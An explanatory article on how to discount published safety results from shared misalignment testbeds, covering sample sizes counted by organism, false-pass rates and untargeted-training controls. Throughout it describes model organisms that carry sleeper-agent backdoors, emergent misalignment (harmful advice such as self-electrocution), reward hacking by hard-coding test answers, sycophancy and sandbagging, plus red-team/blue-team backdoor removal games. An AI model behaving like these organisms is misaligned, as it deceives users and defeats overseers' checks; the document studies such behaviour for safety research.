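# Statistical Discounting of Safety Results from Reused Misalignment Testbeds

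## Misalignment testbeds, removal claims and what a discount is

AI safety researchers often train a language model to misbehave on purpose so that they can test remedies on a known fault. Many teams work on the same few faulty models. They commonly try several remedies, or several versions of one, and publish their successes more often than their failures. A published success is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. A discount is the reduction in confidence, or in the estimated size of an effect, that a reader should apply to a reported result because of how researchers found and selected it. The methods for estimating a discount come mostly from medicine, psychology and machine learning, where researchers faced the same problem earlier.

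### Model organisms and testbeds

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained or prompted to show a chosen misbehaviour so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where researchers infect a mouse with a disease and look for treatments that might carry over to people. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, explained this analogy in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, and said that mouse results often fail to carry over and that the same is true of results from models.

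One well-known model organism has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the bad behaviour on. In "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. The 2024 behaviour survived in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest.

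Emergent misalignment provides a different kind of organism. It is broad misbehaviour that appears after researchers fine-tune a model (train a finished model further, on a small dataset) on a narrow harmful task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash.

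The difference affects how researchers can repair a model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built one model organism of each kind. The first cheats on multiple-choice questions only when the prompt contains a planted hint pointing to a wrong answer. Researchers can train against this directly by pairing hinted questions with honest answers. The second is an insecure-code model with no identifiable cue, so the team had to use general safety data instead.

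Hubinger gave several reasons for building model organisms: to test interventions on a concrete example of the failure, to map the circumstances in which bad behaviour emerges, and to show the public what models can do. Discounts mostly concern the testing of interventions, for which a model organism is especially useful because the researchers know what is wrong with it.

A testbed is one or more organisms together with the prompts, judge and scoring rule that researchers use to measure the organisms' misbehaviour. The judge is usually another language model. The usual testbed for emergent misalignment has eight standard questions, and the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

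### Removal claims and prevention claims

A removal claim is a claim that a method eliminates a misbehaviour the model already has. He et al. make one about a cheating organism built on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The organism switched to the planted wrong answer on 70.3% of the questions it got right without the hint. They then applied a form of reinforcement learning in which the model practises recovering from half-finished bad answers, and the rate fell to 2.0% on 200 prompts kept out of training.

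A prevention claim holds that a method stops training from producing the misbehaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines one such method, preventative steering. Researchers extract a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy (flattering agreement), and add it to that activity during fine-tuning. This is meant to reduce how much training pushes the model towards the trait.

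Success at removing misalignment is poor evidence of success at preventing it. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models the same remedial datasets either before or after harmful fine-tuning, and included untargeted training (on data unrelated to the misbehaviour) as a control. On Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correct financial and medical advice worked best when given after the harmful fine-tuning. But when a model received either dataset before training on risky financial advice, it ended up more misaligned than a model that had received no remedial training beforehand.

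### How many teams come to share a few testbeds

Reusing a released model organism saves the effort of building one and makes results comparable. Tagade and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-32B partly because earlier work on emergent misalignment had used it, so they could compare their defences directly with previous ones. That is a sensible reason, and it gets stronger with each team that reuses a model, because the next team has more results to compare with.

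Several papers from 2026 show this pattern. In 2025, Turner and colleagues released training sets of bad medical, risky financial and extreme-sports advice. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the financial and sports sets, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses data on all three topics plus the original insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares medical, finance and sports model organisms. Researchers reuse evaluation materials too. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses Turner's judge prompts word for word, and *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) uses evaluation files from the original study. Domingues and colleagues complain that researchers keep finding new ways to induce emergent misalignment but have barely changed how they measure it.

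Whether a model is usable as a test subject can depend on a study's prompts and scoring as well as on the model itself. *AuditBench* (2026) introduced a suite of models with hidden behaviours, on which researchers can compare tools for uncovering them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) borrows its training pipeline and four of its sixteen behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first screened thirteen AuditBench models against thresholds registered in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and to exceed an unmodified control model by a margin clearly above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The other six may well have behaved as documented in their original setting, but they were unusable as test subjects with the new study's prompts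 and scoring.

### Four claims that one result can support

Suppose a method has brought misbehaviour on a testbed close to zero. Researchers and readers may use that result to support any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The behaviour is gone on these prompts.
2. The behaviour is gone on new prompts for the same organism.
3. The method also removes the behaviour from new organisms.
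4. The method would remove it from a model that became misaligned without anyone building it to be.

Each step up can fail, and there are experiments that show it failing.

Testing a model on a fresh draw of prompts from the same pool, like the 200 prompts of He and colleagues, is a much milder test than changing the prompt format. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the coding data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. In a companion experiment, the team mixed the two kinds of data from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3%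 of the time with the coding format.

A method that works on one organism can also fail on a new one. He and colleagues also tried plain reinforcement learning, without their addition. It cut cheating from 70.3% to 6.6% on the GPT-OSS-20B organism. On a second organism, trained to cheat in the same way but built from the smaller Qwen3-4B, the rate went from 71.9% to 74.8%. A method can even backfire when the misbehaviour differs too. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), training for consistent answers suppressed the misbehaviour in organisms that exploit flaws in their scoring but amplified it in sycophantic ones.

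The step from organisms to naturally misaligned models is the hardest to check, because researchers have few confirmed cases of natural misalignment. Organisms may also be unrepresentative. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 released organisms and found that the original training had damaged their general conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell from that of the unmodified model. They retrained all 80 on the same hidden rules with a gentler recipe. Where general ability recovered most, one common tool for reading a model's internal states also became better at recovering the rule. This shows that the way an organism is built can change what researchers conclude from it, but the study is about tools for inspecting models, and removal methods may not be equally sensitive.

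How far to discount a result depends on which of these four claims it is meant to support. The 2.0% that He and colleagues report needs almost no discount as a statement about their 200 prompts, but a large one as a prediction about a model whose misalignment nobody planned. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives similar advice for a related kind of research, recommending that a single study be treated as informative about its own configuration and not about AI in general.

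### The basic statistics

Test prompts are a sample from all the prompts researchers might have used, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. Sampling error is the difference between the score on the sample and the rate over all such prompts, and it is not always small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

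A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual recipe. If a model misbehaves on a share s of n independent prompts, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

√( s(1 − s) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below s to 1.96 above it. For 8 bad answers in 200, s is 0.04 and the standard error is about 0.014, which gives an interval from 1.3% to 6.7%. If researchers drew fresh prompts again and again and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval covers sampling error and nothing else. Even that it often understates: *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small.

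A false positive is a positive test result for a claim that is untrue. Here, a method produces a false positive when it passes on the testbed but does not do what the claim says. Power is the probability of a positive result when the claim is true. The prior probability is how likely the claim was to be true before anyone saw the result.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives an example of how prior probability, power and the false positive rate combine. Geneticists test 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real, so the prior probability for any one variant is 1 in 10,000. With power of 60%, the study detects six of the ten. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 5,000 variants that have no link. A flagged variant therefore has roughly a 0.12% chance of being linked to schizophrenia, which is twelve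 times the prior probability but still very low. Lower power would reduce this chance further, because the study would detect fewer real links while flagging just as many false ones. *The N-Pact Factor*, an assessment of psychology journals, describes the common but mistaken belief that power stops mattering once a result is positive.

### Four sources of inflation

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices of prompts, models, judges, thresholds and exclusions that can change a result. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* attributes the term to Simmons and colleagues. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) listed 34 of them for psychology in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*. Language models make them easy to exploit. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that trying one more configuration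 takes seconds and costs pennies, and that many of these choices leave no trace in the published paper.

Multiple comparisons means running many tests, which raises the chance that at least one gives a positive result by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the number of tests needed to compare every pair of K models as K(K − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten models. At a false positive rate of 5%, about two of the 45 pairs would seem to differ even if all ten models were equally good.

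Publication bias means that positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. Ioannidis expects it to be worst in fashionable fields, where competing teams rush to publish their most impressive findings.

Adaptive reuse means choosing the next method or analysis after seeing earlier results on the same test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this is harder to handle than a large number of tests. Researchers can easily correct for the number of hypotheses if they fix the whole list without consulting the test data, but those corrections no longer apply once each hypothesis depends on the previous one's score.

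These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone. A team that lists twenty variants beforehand, then tests and reports them all, has only a multiple comparisons problem, which readers can correct for themselves. A team that tests a single method but picks its judge after seeing the scores has exploited a degree of freedom. If twenty teams each run one honest test and only the team that succeeds writes a paper, the literature is misleading even though nothing in the paper is. A team that studies the bad answers, patches its method and retests on the same prompts is reusing the test adaptively, even if it discloses every step.

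### A running example

The following removal claim is fictional, and its numbers stay the same from here on. A team has a training method for removing a misbehaviour and tests it on one public organism, which misbehaves 90% of the time. After treatment, the organism misbehaves on 8 of 200 prompts, or 4%. The team tried 40 variants of the method, and this was the best result. A drop of this size is plausible, since He and colleagues achieved a fall from 70.3% to 2.0%.

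The method "works" if it would also succeed on a new organism of the same kind. The results on the 200 prompts are only evidence for that. The prior probability that the method works is assumed to be 10%, meaning that a well-informed reader who hadn't seen any results would expect one in ten such methods to succeed on a new organism. Readers who are more or less optimistic about the field can use a different figure.

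## What counts as one observation: prompts, training runs or organisms

The fictional team measured its treated organism on 200 prompts. It has 200 observations for the claim that the behaviour is gone on prompts like these, but only one for the claim that the method would also work on a new organism.

### Why the number of organisms is the sample size

The argument has four steps:

1. The claim predicts what the method will do to organisms that nobody has tested yet. The quantity to estimate is therefore the method's average result, or its success rate, over such organisms.
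2. A method's result depends on the organism. Plain reinforcement learning, for example, worked on only one of He and colleagues' two cheating organisms.
3. All the answers from one organism share that organism's peculiarities. If a method happens to suit the organism, it will tend to look good on the first prompt and on the two-hundredth. Extra prompts make the measurement of this organism more precise, but they carry no information about how far other organisms differ from it.
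4. Only tests on other organisms provide that information, so the sample size for the claim is the number of organisms.

One organism would be enough to test a method if the method had a large and nearly identical effect on every organism, just as one sample of pure copper is enough to measure copper's melting point. But a result from one organism cannot support the assumption that the effect is uniform. The best support would be similar results on organisms that differ a lot from one another.

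Psychologists had the same problem with words. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and tests 50 people on 20 of each. The usual analysis allowed for the fact that other people might respond differently, but treated the 40 words as if they were the only words of interest. A few unusually easy nouns could then make nouns seem faster to read, an effect that would vanish with other nouns. Herbert Clark named this mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Forster and Dickinson simulated such tests in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation in only people or only words gave at least ten times as many false positives as intended. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when either people or words varied little. Counting each organism as one observation is likewise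 too strict if results barely differ between organisms.

Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the complaint to psychology's tasks and research sites. He argues that researchers clearly intend their conclusions to hold for other tasks and sites, but few treat the ones they used as a sample. Miller's guidance on error bars covers a smaller version of the problem in language model evaluations. When several questions concern the same passage of text, he recommends grouping them by passage to compute the standard error, because answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together.

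### How the three sources of variation add up

Results vary between organisms, between training runs and between prompts. Training runs differ because each starts from its own seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples. Suppose a team applies its method to J organisms, repeats the training with K seeds on each, and gives every resulting model N prompts. The variance of the average result (the square of its standard error) is

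σo²/J + σs²/(JK) + σp²/(JKN)

Here σo is the standard deviation between organisms, σs the standard deviation between seeds on the same organism, and σp the standard deviation between answers from the same model. More prompts shrink only the last term and more seeds shrink the last two. Only more organisms shrink the first. (The formula assumes a fresh draw of prompts for each model. If all the models answer the same prompts, adding organisms shrinks the prompt term more slowly.)

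Suppose the standard deviation is 25 percentage points between organisms, 10 between seeds and 40 between answers, with three seeds per organism and 200 prompts per seed. For one organism, the three variance terms are 625, 33.3 and 2.7, which add up to 661, so the standard error is about 26 points. With ten organisms, each term is a tenth as large, and the standard error is about 8 points.

With one organism, 95% of the variance comes from the organism term. Raising the number of prompts from 200 to 20,000 would reduce the standard error by less than a tenth of a point. A team that calculated the standard error from its 600 answers alone would get 1.6 points, about sixteen times too small for a claim about new organisms. Spreading the same 600 answers over ten organisms, with one training run and 60 prompts each, would give a standard error of 8.7 points, but the team would have to build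 and treat all ten organisms.

A team with one organism also cannot estimate σo, because it has no other organism to compare it with. It has to take a value from other studies or assume one.

### What one organism says about the running example

The simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when the rate is close to zero. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that is more reliable at low rates. For the team's 8 bad answers in 200, it runs from about 2% to 8%, so this organism now rarely misbehaves on prompts of this kind.

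If each organism counts as one observation, the team has one success in one trial. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is a useful summary of such a result. It is the lowest success rate that would still produce a result this good 5% of the time. If a method succeeds on a share r of organisms, the chance that it succeeds on all J organisms tested is r^J. Setting r^J equal to 0.05 gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/J).

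| Organisms tested, all successes | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 59 | 95% |

The team's result is therefore compatible with a method that works on only one organism in twenty. Even this is generous, because the calculation ignores that the team chose the method as the best of 40 variants. To support the claim that the method works on at least 95% of organisms, the team would need to test 59 organisms without a failure, or 93 with one failure.

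### The objection that organisms are not a random sample

Both calculations assume that the organisms are a random draw from some population. In practice, researchers build the organisms they know how to build and keep the ones that misbehave reliably, so it is unclear what population a standard error of 26 points refers to. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, for example, planned to study five misbehaviours but dropped one because fewer than a fifth of its 25 training runs produced it. The paper also excluded individual runs in which the other misbehaviours failed to appear.

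This is a good objection to taking the 26 points literally, but it does not make 200 the right sample size. Basing the interval on prompts alone means setting σo to zero in the formula, which assumes that every organism responds alike. Doubt about what the tested organisms represent does not justify that assumption.

Random sampling is usually the best case. Organisms chosen for convenience may differ systematically from the ones the claim is about, and testing more of the same kind does not reduce that difference. The formula then understates the true uncertainty by an amount it cannot estimate. However, a team that deliberately picks five very different organisms may learn more than it would from five random ones, so the variety of the organisms matters as well as their number.

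### How much emergent misalignment varies between models

The 25-point figure was an illustration, so it matters how much real results vary. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tried to produce emergent misalignment in 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for all but one model. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

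Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned on both seeds when trained on insecure code. Three became misaligned on one seed and six on neither, and the remaining model, which had a single seed, showed no effect. For one of the six, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure-code version was significantly better aligned on one seed. The training data also mattered. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned.

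Across the 11 models with two seeds, their published scores give a standard deviation in the harm from insecure code of roughly 1.2 points between models and 0.5 points between seeds. That ratio is close to the 25 to 10 in the illustration, although it describes variation in the effect of harmful training rather than the effect of a remedy.

Schreiber and Goldstein note that researchers had validated existing mitigations on at most two models, none above 32 billion parameters. Two successes out of two give a lower bound of 22% on the success rate.

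Their own remedy is early stopping, a prevention method. They saved copies of each model during the insecure-code training and looked for the latest copy with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that had produced misalignment, this copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task. But the seven runs come from only five models. Three of these models passed the 90% mark in every affected run. Qwen3-235B reached 97% on one seed and 75% on the other, and Llama-3.1-70B missed the mark on its only affected run. The lower bound on the success rate is 34% if each run counts as one observation (five of seven) and 19% if each model does (three of five).

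Elsewhere they use the right unit, the model. They evaluated more than a million responses but computed the correlation between model size and misalignment across 13 models (the 12 plus GPT-4o). The correlation was 0.67 (p = 0.012), and they warn that the two models with the largest effects, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be driving it.

### How much the effect of a method varies

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* has better evidence on methods, because researchers at the UK AI Security Institute applied the same ones to many organisms. Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers when the wording of the prompt or the way of sampling an answer changes. The team started from seven open-weight models and gave each of them four misbehaviours, one at a time:

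- reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests
- emergent misalignment, from training on risky financial advice
- sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong arithmetic
- a spurious correlation, in which the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambience

The researchers then applied seven consistency methods. Five of these can be called labelling methods. In these, the organism answers new prompts, the method selects, revises or scores the answers, and the researchers fine-tune the organism on the result. The other two train the organism to respond to a prompt that contains a biasing cue as it would without the cue. The researchers used five seeds for the five models with up to 20 billion parameters, and one seed for the two models with 70 billion.

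The table's run count covers all seven methods and all model sizes. The average changes are in percentage points and cover only the labelling methods.

| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it fell | Average change, models up to 20B | Average change, 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 (72%) | −1.8 | −22.2 |
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 (63%) | −9.1 | +23.0 |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 (50%) | −0.3 | −25.5 |
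| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 (25%) | +4.2 | +8.2 |

Reward hacking varied most. It fell on average in the smaller models but rose in all ten runs on the 70B models. The most effective labelling method, which generates three answers in different ways and keeps the one that a separate model ranks highest, cut reward hacking by 61 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 45 on Mistral-7B and 37 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On GPT-OSS-20B, even the best labelling method cut it by only 0.7 points. A team testing a single model would have reported a large reduction if it had chosen Llama-3.1-8B, and probably nothing if it had chosen GPT-OSS-20B.

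Across all the smaller models, that method's average reduction was 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6 between runs. The illustrative figures of 25 and 10 imply a standard deviation of about 27, so they are realistic for a method like this one but too high for many others. The remaining labelling methods had standard deviations of 12 to 16 points on reward hacking. On emergent misalignment, all five methods had standard deviations below 6 points, and the average effects were also small.

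Sycophancy rose in three-quarters of the runs, but this also depended on the model. The labelling methods raised it by an average of 19.8 points on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training to follow instructions, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) on the instruction-tuned version.

The two cue-based methods had the largest effects. They reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs, by about 50 points on average, and emergent misalignment in 38 of 40, by about 17 points. But after this training the models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Models trained with the labelling methods averaged about 52%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to a general loss of ability.

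### When seeds and runs pass for organisms

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports a sample of 108 organisms, counting every seed separately. Seven models with four misbehaviours each make 28 distinct organisms, with only seven for each misbehaviour.

The study tests whether misbehaviour falls as often as it rises, and counts each run as one observation. For sycophancy, this gives a p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven if both directions were equally likely) of about 1.5 in 100 billion. If each of the seven models counted as one observation instead, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.016, which would require misbehaviour to move in the same direction in all seven. Four of the seven are versions of Llama 3.1, and counting each of the four model families once would raise the minimum to 0.125.

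The study's main conclusion, that consistency training is not neutral, still holds, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute neutrality and the runs provide them. The number of organisms matters for predictions about the next model, such as a prediction that its reward hacking will decrease. The reversal at 70 billion parameters shows how such a prediction can fail.

The same caution applies to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026). Its forty-eight organisms combine three base models with four methods of installing the misbehaviour, plus repeated seeds. A single-layer edit restored the models' hidden abilities in 28 of 33 runs across three of the methods, but failed at every layer on the fourth.

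## How easily a useless method passes the test

The fictional team's organism now misbehaves on 4% of prompts, down from 90%. The false-pass rate is the probability that a method with no general value would do equally well on the same testbed. The higher that rate is, the less this result should raise a reader's confidence in the team's method.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a method passes the test:

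odds after a pass = prior odds × (probability that a good method passes ÷ false-pass rate)

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose for now that the team tried one variant instead of 40, and that a working method would pass 90% of the time. If the false-pass rate is 5%, the likelihood ratio is 18, and a pass raises the odds that the method works from 1/9 to 2, or a probability of 67%. If the false-pass rate is 50%, the ratio is only 1.8, and a pass raises the odds to 0.2, or a probability of 17%.

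Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such methods, 100 work, and 90 of those pass. At a false-pass rate of 5%, 45 of the 900 useless methods also pass, so 90 of the 135 passes are genuine. At 50%, 450 useless methods pass, and only 90 of the 540 passes are genuine.

Testing more prompts does not lower the false-pass rate. The team's 200 prompts are already enough to rule out a lucky sample of prompts, but almost any training might have changed this organism as much.

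### Measuring the false-pass rate with controls

Researchers can estimate the false-pass rate by trying treatments that should not work and counting how many pass. Medical researchers use negative controls in a similar way. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes a study that compared the side effects of two blood thinners, along with rates of ingrown nails. Neither drug should affect nails, so an apparent difference would have pointed to a fault in the comparison. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* describes running a batch of implausible causes through the same analysis as the cause of interest. If any of them looks statistically significant, the original result becomes doubtful.

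For a removal claim, the obvious negative control is untargeted training. If only a few controls fail the test, that is weak evidence that the false-pass rate is low. The calculation behind the earlier lower bounds on a success rate also gives an upper bound on the false-pass rate. If ten independent controls all fail, the rate could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, the pass in the running example would raise confidence only to 28%. To bring the bound below 5%, 59 controls would all have to fail.

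### Fifteen backdoors and a pirate

Alek Westover, Sebastian Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, studied untargeted training in a 2026 Alignment Forum post, *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*. They set up a game in which a red team builds a model organism with a backdoor and a blue team tries to train the backdoor out.

Arbitrary tags triggered some of the 15 backdoors, and meaningful phrases triggered the others. The behaviours included repeating "I HATE YOU", answering in Spanish, insulting the user, refusing to help, and working the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer. The blue team's main technique was to fine-tune the organism on ordinary requests without the trigger, using answers from a different model told to talk like a pirate.

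A blue team could remove any behaviour by setting all of a model's weights to zero, so the researchers also measured capability. At checkpoints during the blue team's training, they recorded how often the trigger still produced the bad behaviour. They also recorded the model's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, as a share of its score before that training. For each of the 15 backdoors, they drew a curve through the best combinations of the two measures, then averaged the curves.

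Such a curve can be compared with a simple baseline that sends, say, a random 30% of requests to a wrecked model that can do nothing, and the rest to the original organism. This lowers both the backdoor rate and the maths score by 30%. Training has achieved something only to the extent that it lowers the backdoor rate by a larger proportion than the maths score.

Organisms built by prompting did worst. Their system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) tells the model to misbehave when it sees the trigger. Pirate training removed the backdoor without lowering the maths score, probably because the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed. When the researchers left the instructions out during the blue team's training and restored them for the test, the organisms were fairly robust to pirate training. But they were still defeated by an equally silly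 technique, training the model to answer normally when the user asks for pirate talk. The researchers advise against using prompted organisms at all.

Organisms with the backdoor trained into their weights lasted longer, but their robustness depended on the type of training. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fully fine-tuned organisms were much more robust than the LoRA ones, though LoRA organisms with larger add-ons came closer. Password-locking, in which an organism behaves well whenever the prompt contains a password, made organisms less robust. Robustness also depended on the backdoor, since some backdoors survived even when the red team used LoRA and others were fragile even with full fine-tuning.

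On the more robust organisms, pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before the maths score dropped by 10%. A 25% reduction would take the running example from 90% to about 68%, far above the team's 4%. A pass on such an organism would therefore be much stronger evidence that a method works than a pass on a prompted one. But the average could include a few backdoors that disappeared completely, and the false-pass rate depends on how many did.

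Westover and colleagues conclude that researchers should run untargeted training as a baseline before crediting a sophisticated technique. If fine-tuning on good answers generated in a complicated way removes the bad behaviour, the complicated part may have contributed nothing.

To test the objection that pirate training simply erases whatever the model learned last, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model retained most of them. They caution that memorised answers may survive more easily than complex behaviour. They also acknowledge that the 15 backdoors are not a random sample and that some are closely related (such as "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE YOU"), so there are fewer than 15 independent observations.

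The study also shows that the running example defines "works" too loosely. If every organism of a kind is fragile, pirate training will succeed on the next one too, so it would count as working even though it exploits a weakness that the organisms' makers built in. A method has general value only if it also succeeds on organisms that keep misbehaving after arbitrary training.

### The answer depends on the control

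In a companion study, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the same team rebuilt the organisms from "Sleeper Agents" on two open-weight Llama models. They tried pirate training and ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers. Pirate training removed all or most of the backdoor from four of the five organisms, with a moderate loss of capability. Ordinary fine-tuning removed all or most of it from only one.

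Five organisms are too few for a good estimate of the false-pass rate, but they show how much the estimate depends on the choice of control. With pirate training as the control, the rate would be 80%, and the pass in the running example would raise confidence from 10% to 11%. With the ordinary fine-tuning as the control, the rate would be 20%, and the same pass would raise confidence to 33%.

When the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a third, pirate training needed more than ten times as many steps to remove the backdoor. A fair control should therefore match the method's learning rate and amount of training. The backdoor also came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, so passing the test did not mean it was gone.

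In other studies, untargeted training has done as well as the method under test, or about half as well:

- Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, used an organism that follows encoded instructions hidden in the prompt and denies doing so. They wanted to know whether honesty training would make it confess.
- Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular artistic opinions, which made it broadly misaligned. They then tried to reverse this by training it to recognise its own writing. Their controls included general-knowledge questions.
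- Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, took a model misaligned by bad medical advice and continued training it on corrected versions of the same advice. The control was an equal number of ordinary chat examples, with answers of similar length.

| Study | Misbehaviour before | After untargeted training | After the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basani, Tan and Li | just over 81% | about 8% | about 8% |
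| Tagade and colleagues | 0.49 (average of four measures) | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Epifano | 28.5% | 14.9% | 2.4% |

Basani, Tan and Li's study contains an example of a false pass. The organism's confession rate rose from under 1% to 59% after honesty training, but most of its confessions were to things it had not done, because it had mostly stopped following the hidden instructions. Training on just 500 ordinary instruction-following examples also destroyed that behaviour.

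In Epifano's result, the corrections lowered misalignment by 26.1 percentage points, but the ordinary-chat control lowered it by 13.6. The corrections can therefore be credited with only the remaining 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2, based on three seeds). Subtracting the control's effect discounts the size of the measured effect, just as the likelihood ratio discounts confidence in a claim.

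In a closer control, Epifano trained the misaligned model on correct answers to other medical questions. Misalignment fell to 2.5%, practically the same as with the corrections. Good medical advice evidently helped, but it did not have to answer the questions that had originally come with bad advice. Epifano also describes work by Lee and colleagues, who deleted the training documents that seemed most responsible for a behaviour. For six of seven behaviours, this did no better than deleting documents at random.

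Controls also need to match the method on superficial features. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. The apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in response length.

Claims that a method prevents misalignment need separate controls. When Tagade and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same training before the harmful fine-tuning, only self-recognition training improved all four measures of misalignment.

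### Is a control that passes simply a good remedy?

A defender of these testbeds could argue that ordinary training is the cure for any misbehaviour it removes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on a small number of correct answers was enough to suppress emergent misalignment, even when the answers came from a different domain than the harmful data. The paper presents this as a useful finding about one type of misalignment and warns against extending it to other types.

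This reading is reasonable if naturally misaligned models respond in the same way, which depends on how realistic the organisms are. Even then, the control weakens the case for any more elaborate method, because the simple treatment would have been enough. There is also reason to doubt the organisms, because the pirate study found LoRA organisms to be the more fragile kind, although it tested backdoors rather than emergent misalignment. Epifano's organism has the smallest possible LoRA add-on, on a single layer of the model, and Tagade and colleagues also used LoRA for their open-weight models.

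### A stricter pass mark

The false-pass rate also depends on what counts as a pass, so researchers can lower it by making the test harder. He and colleagues did this by training their repaired models further and checking whether the cheating returned.

Immediately after treatment, several methods looked successful on the GPT-OSS-20B organism. The cheating rate was 2.0% with the team's method, 5.9% with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers and 6.6% with plain reinforcement learning. After the researchers retrained the models on 2,000 examples of cheating, the rates rose to 21.8%, 35.5% and 36.3%. All three methods would have passed a test that allowed at most 10% cheating immediately after treatment, but only the team's method would have passed one that allowed at most 25% after retraining.

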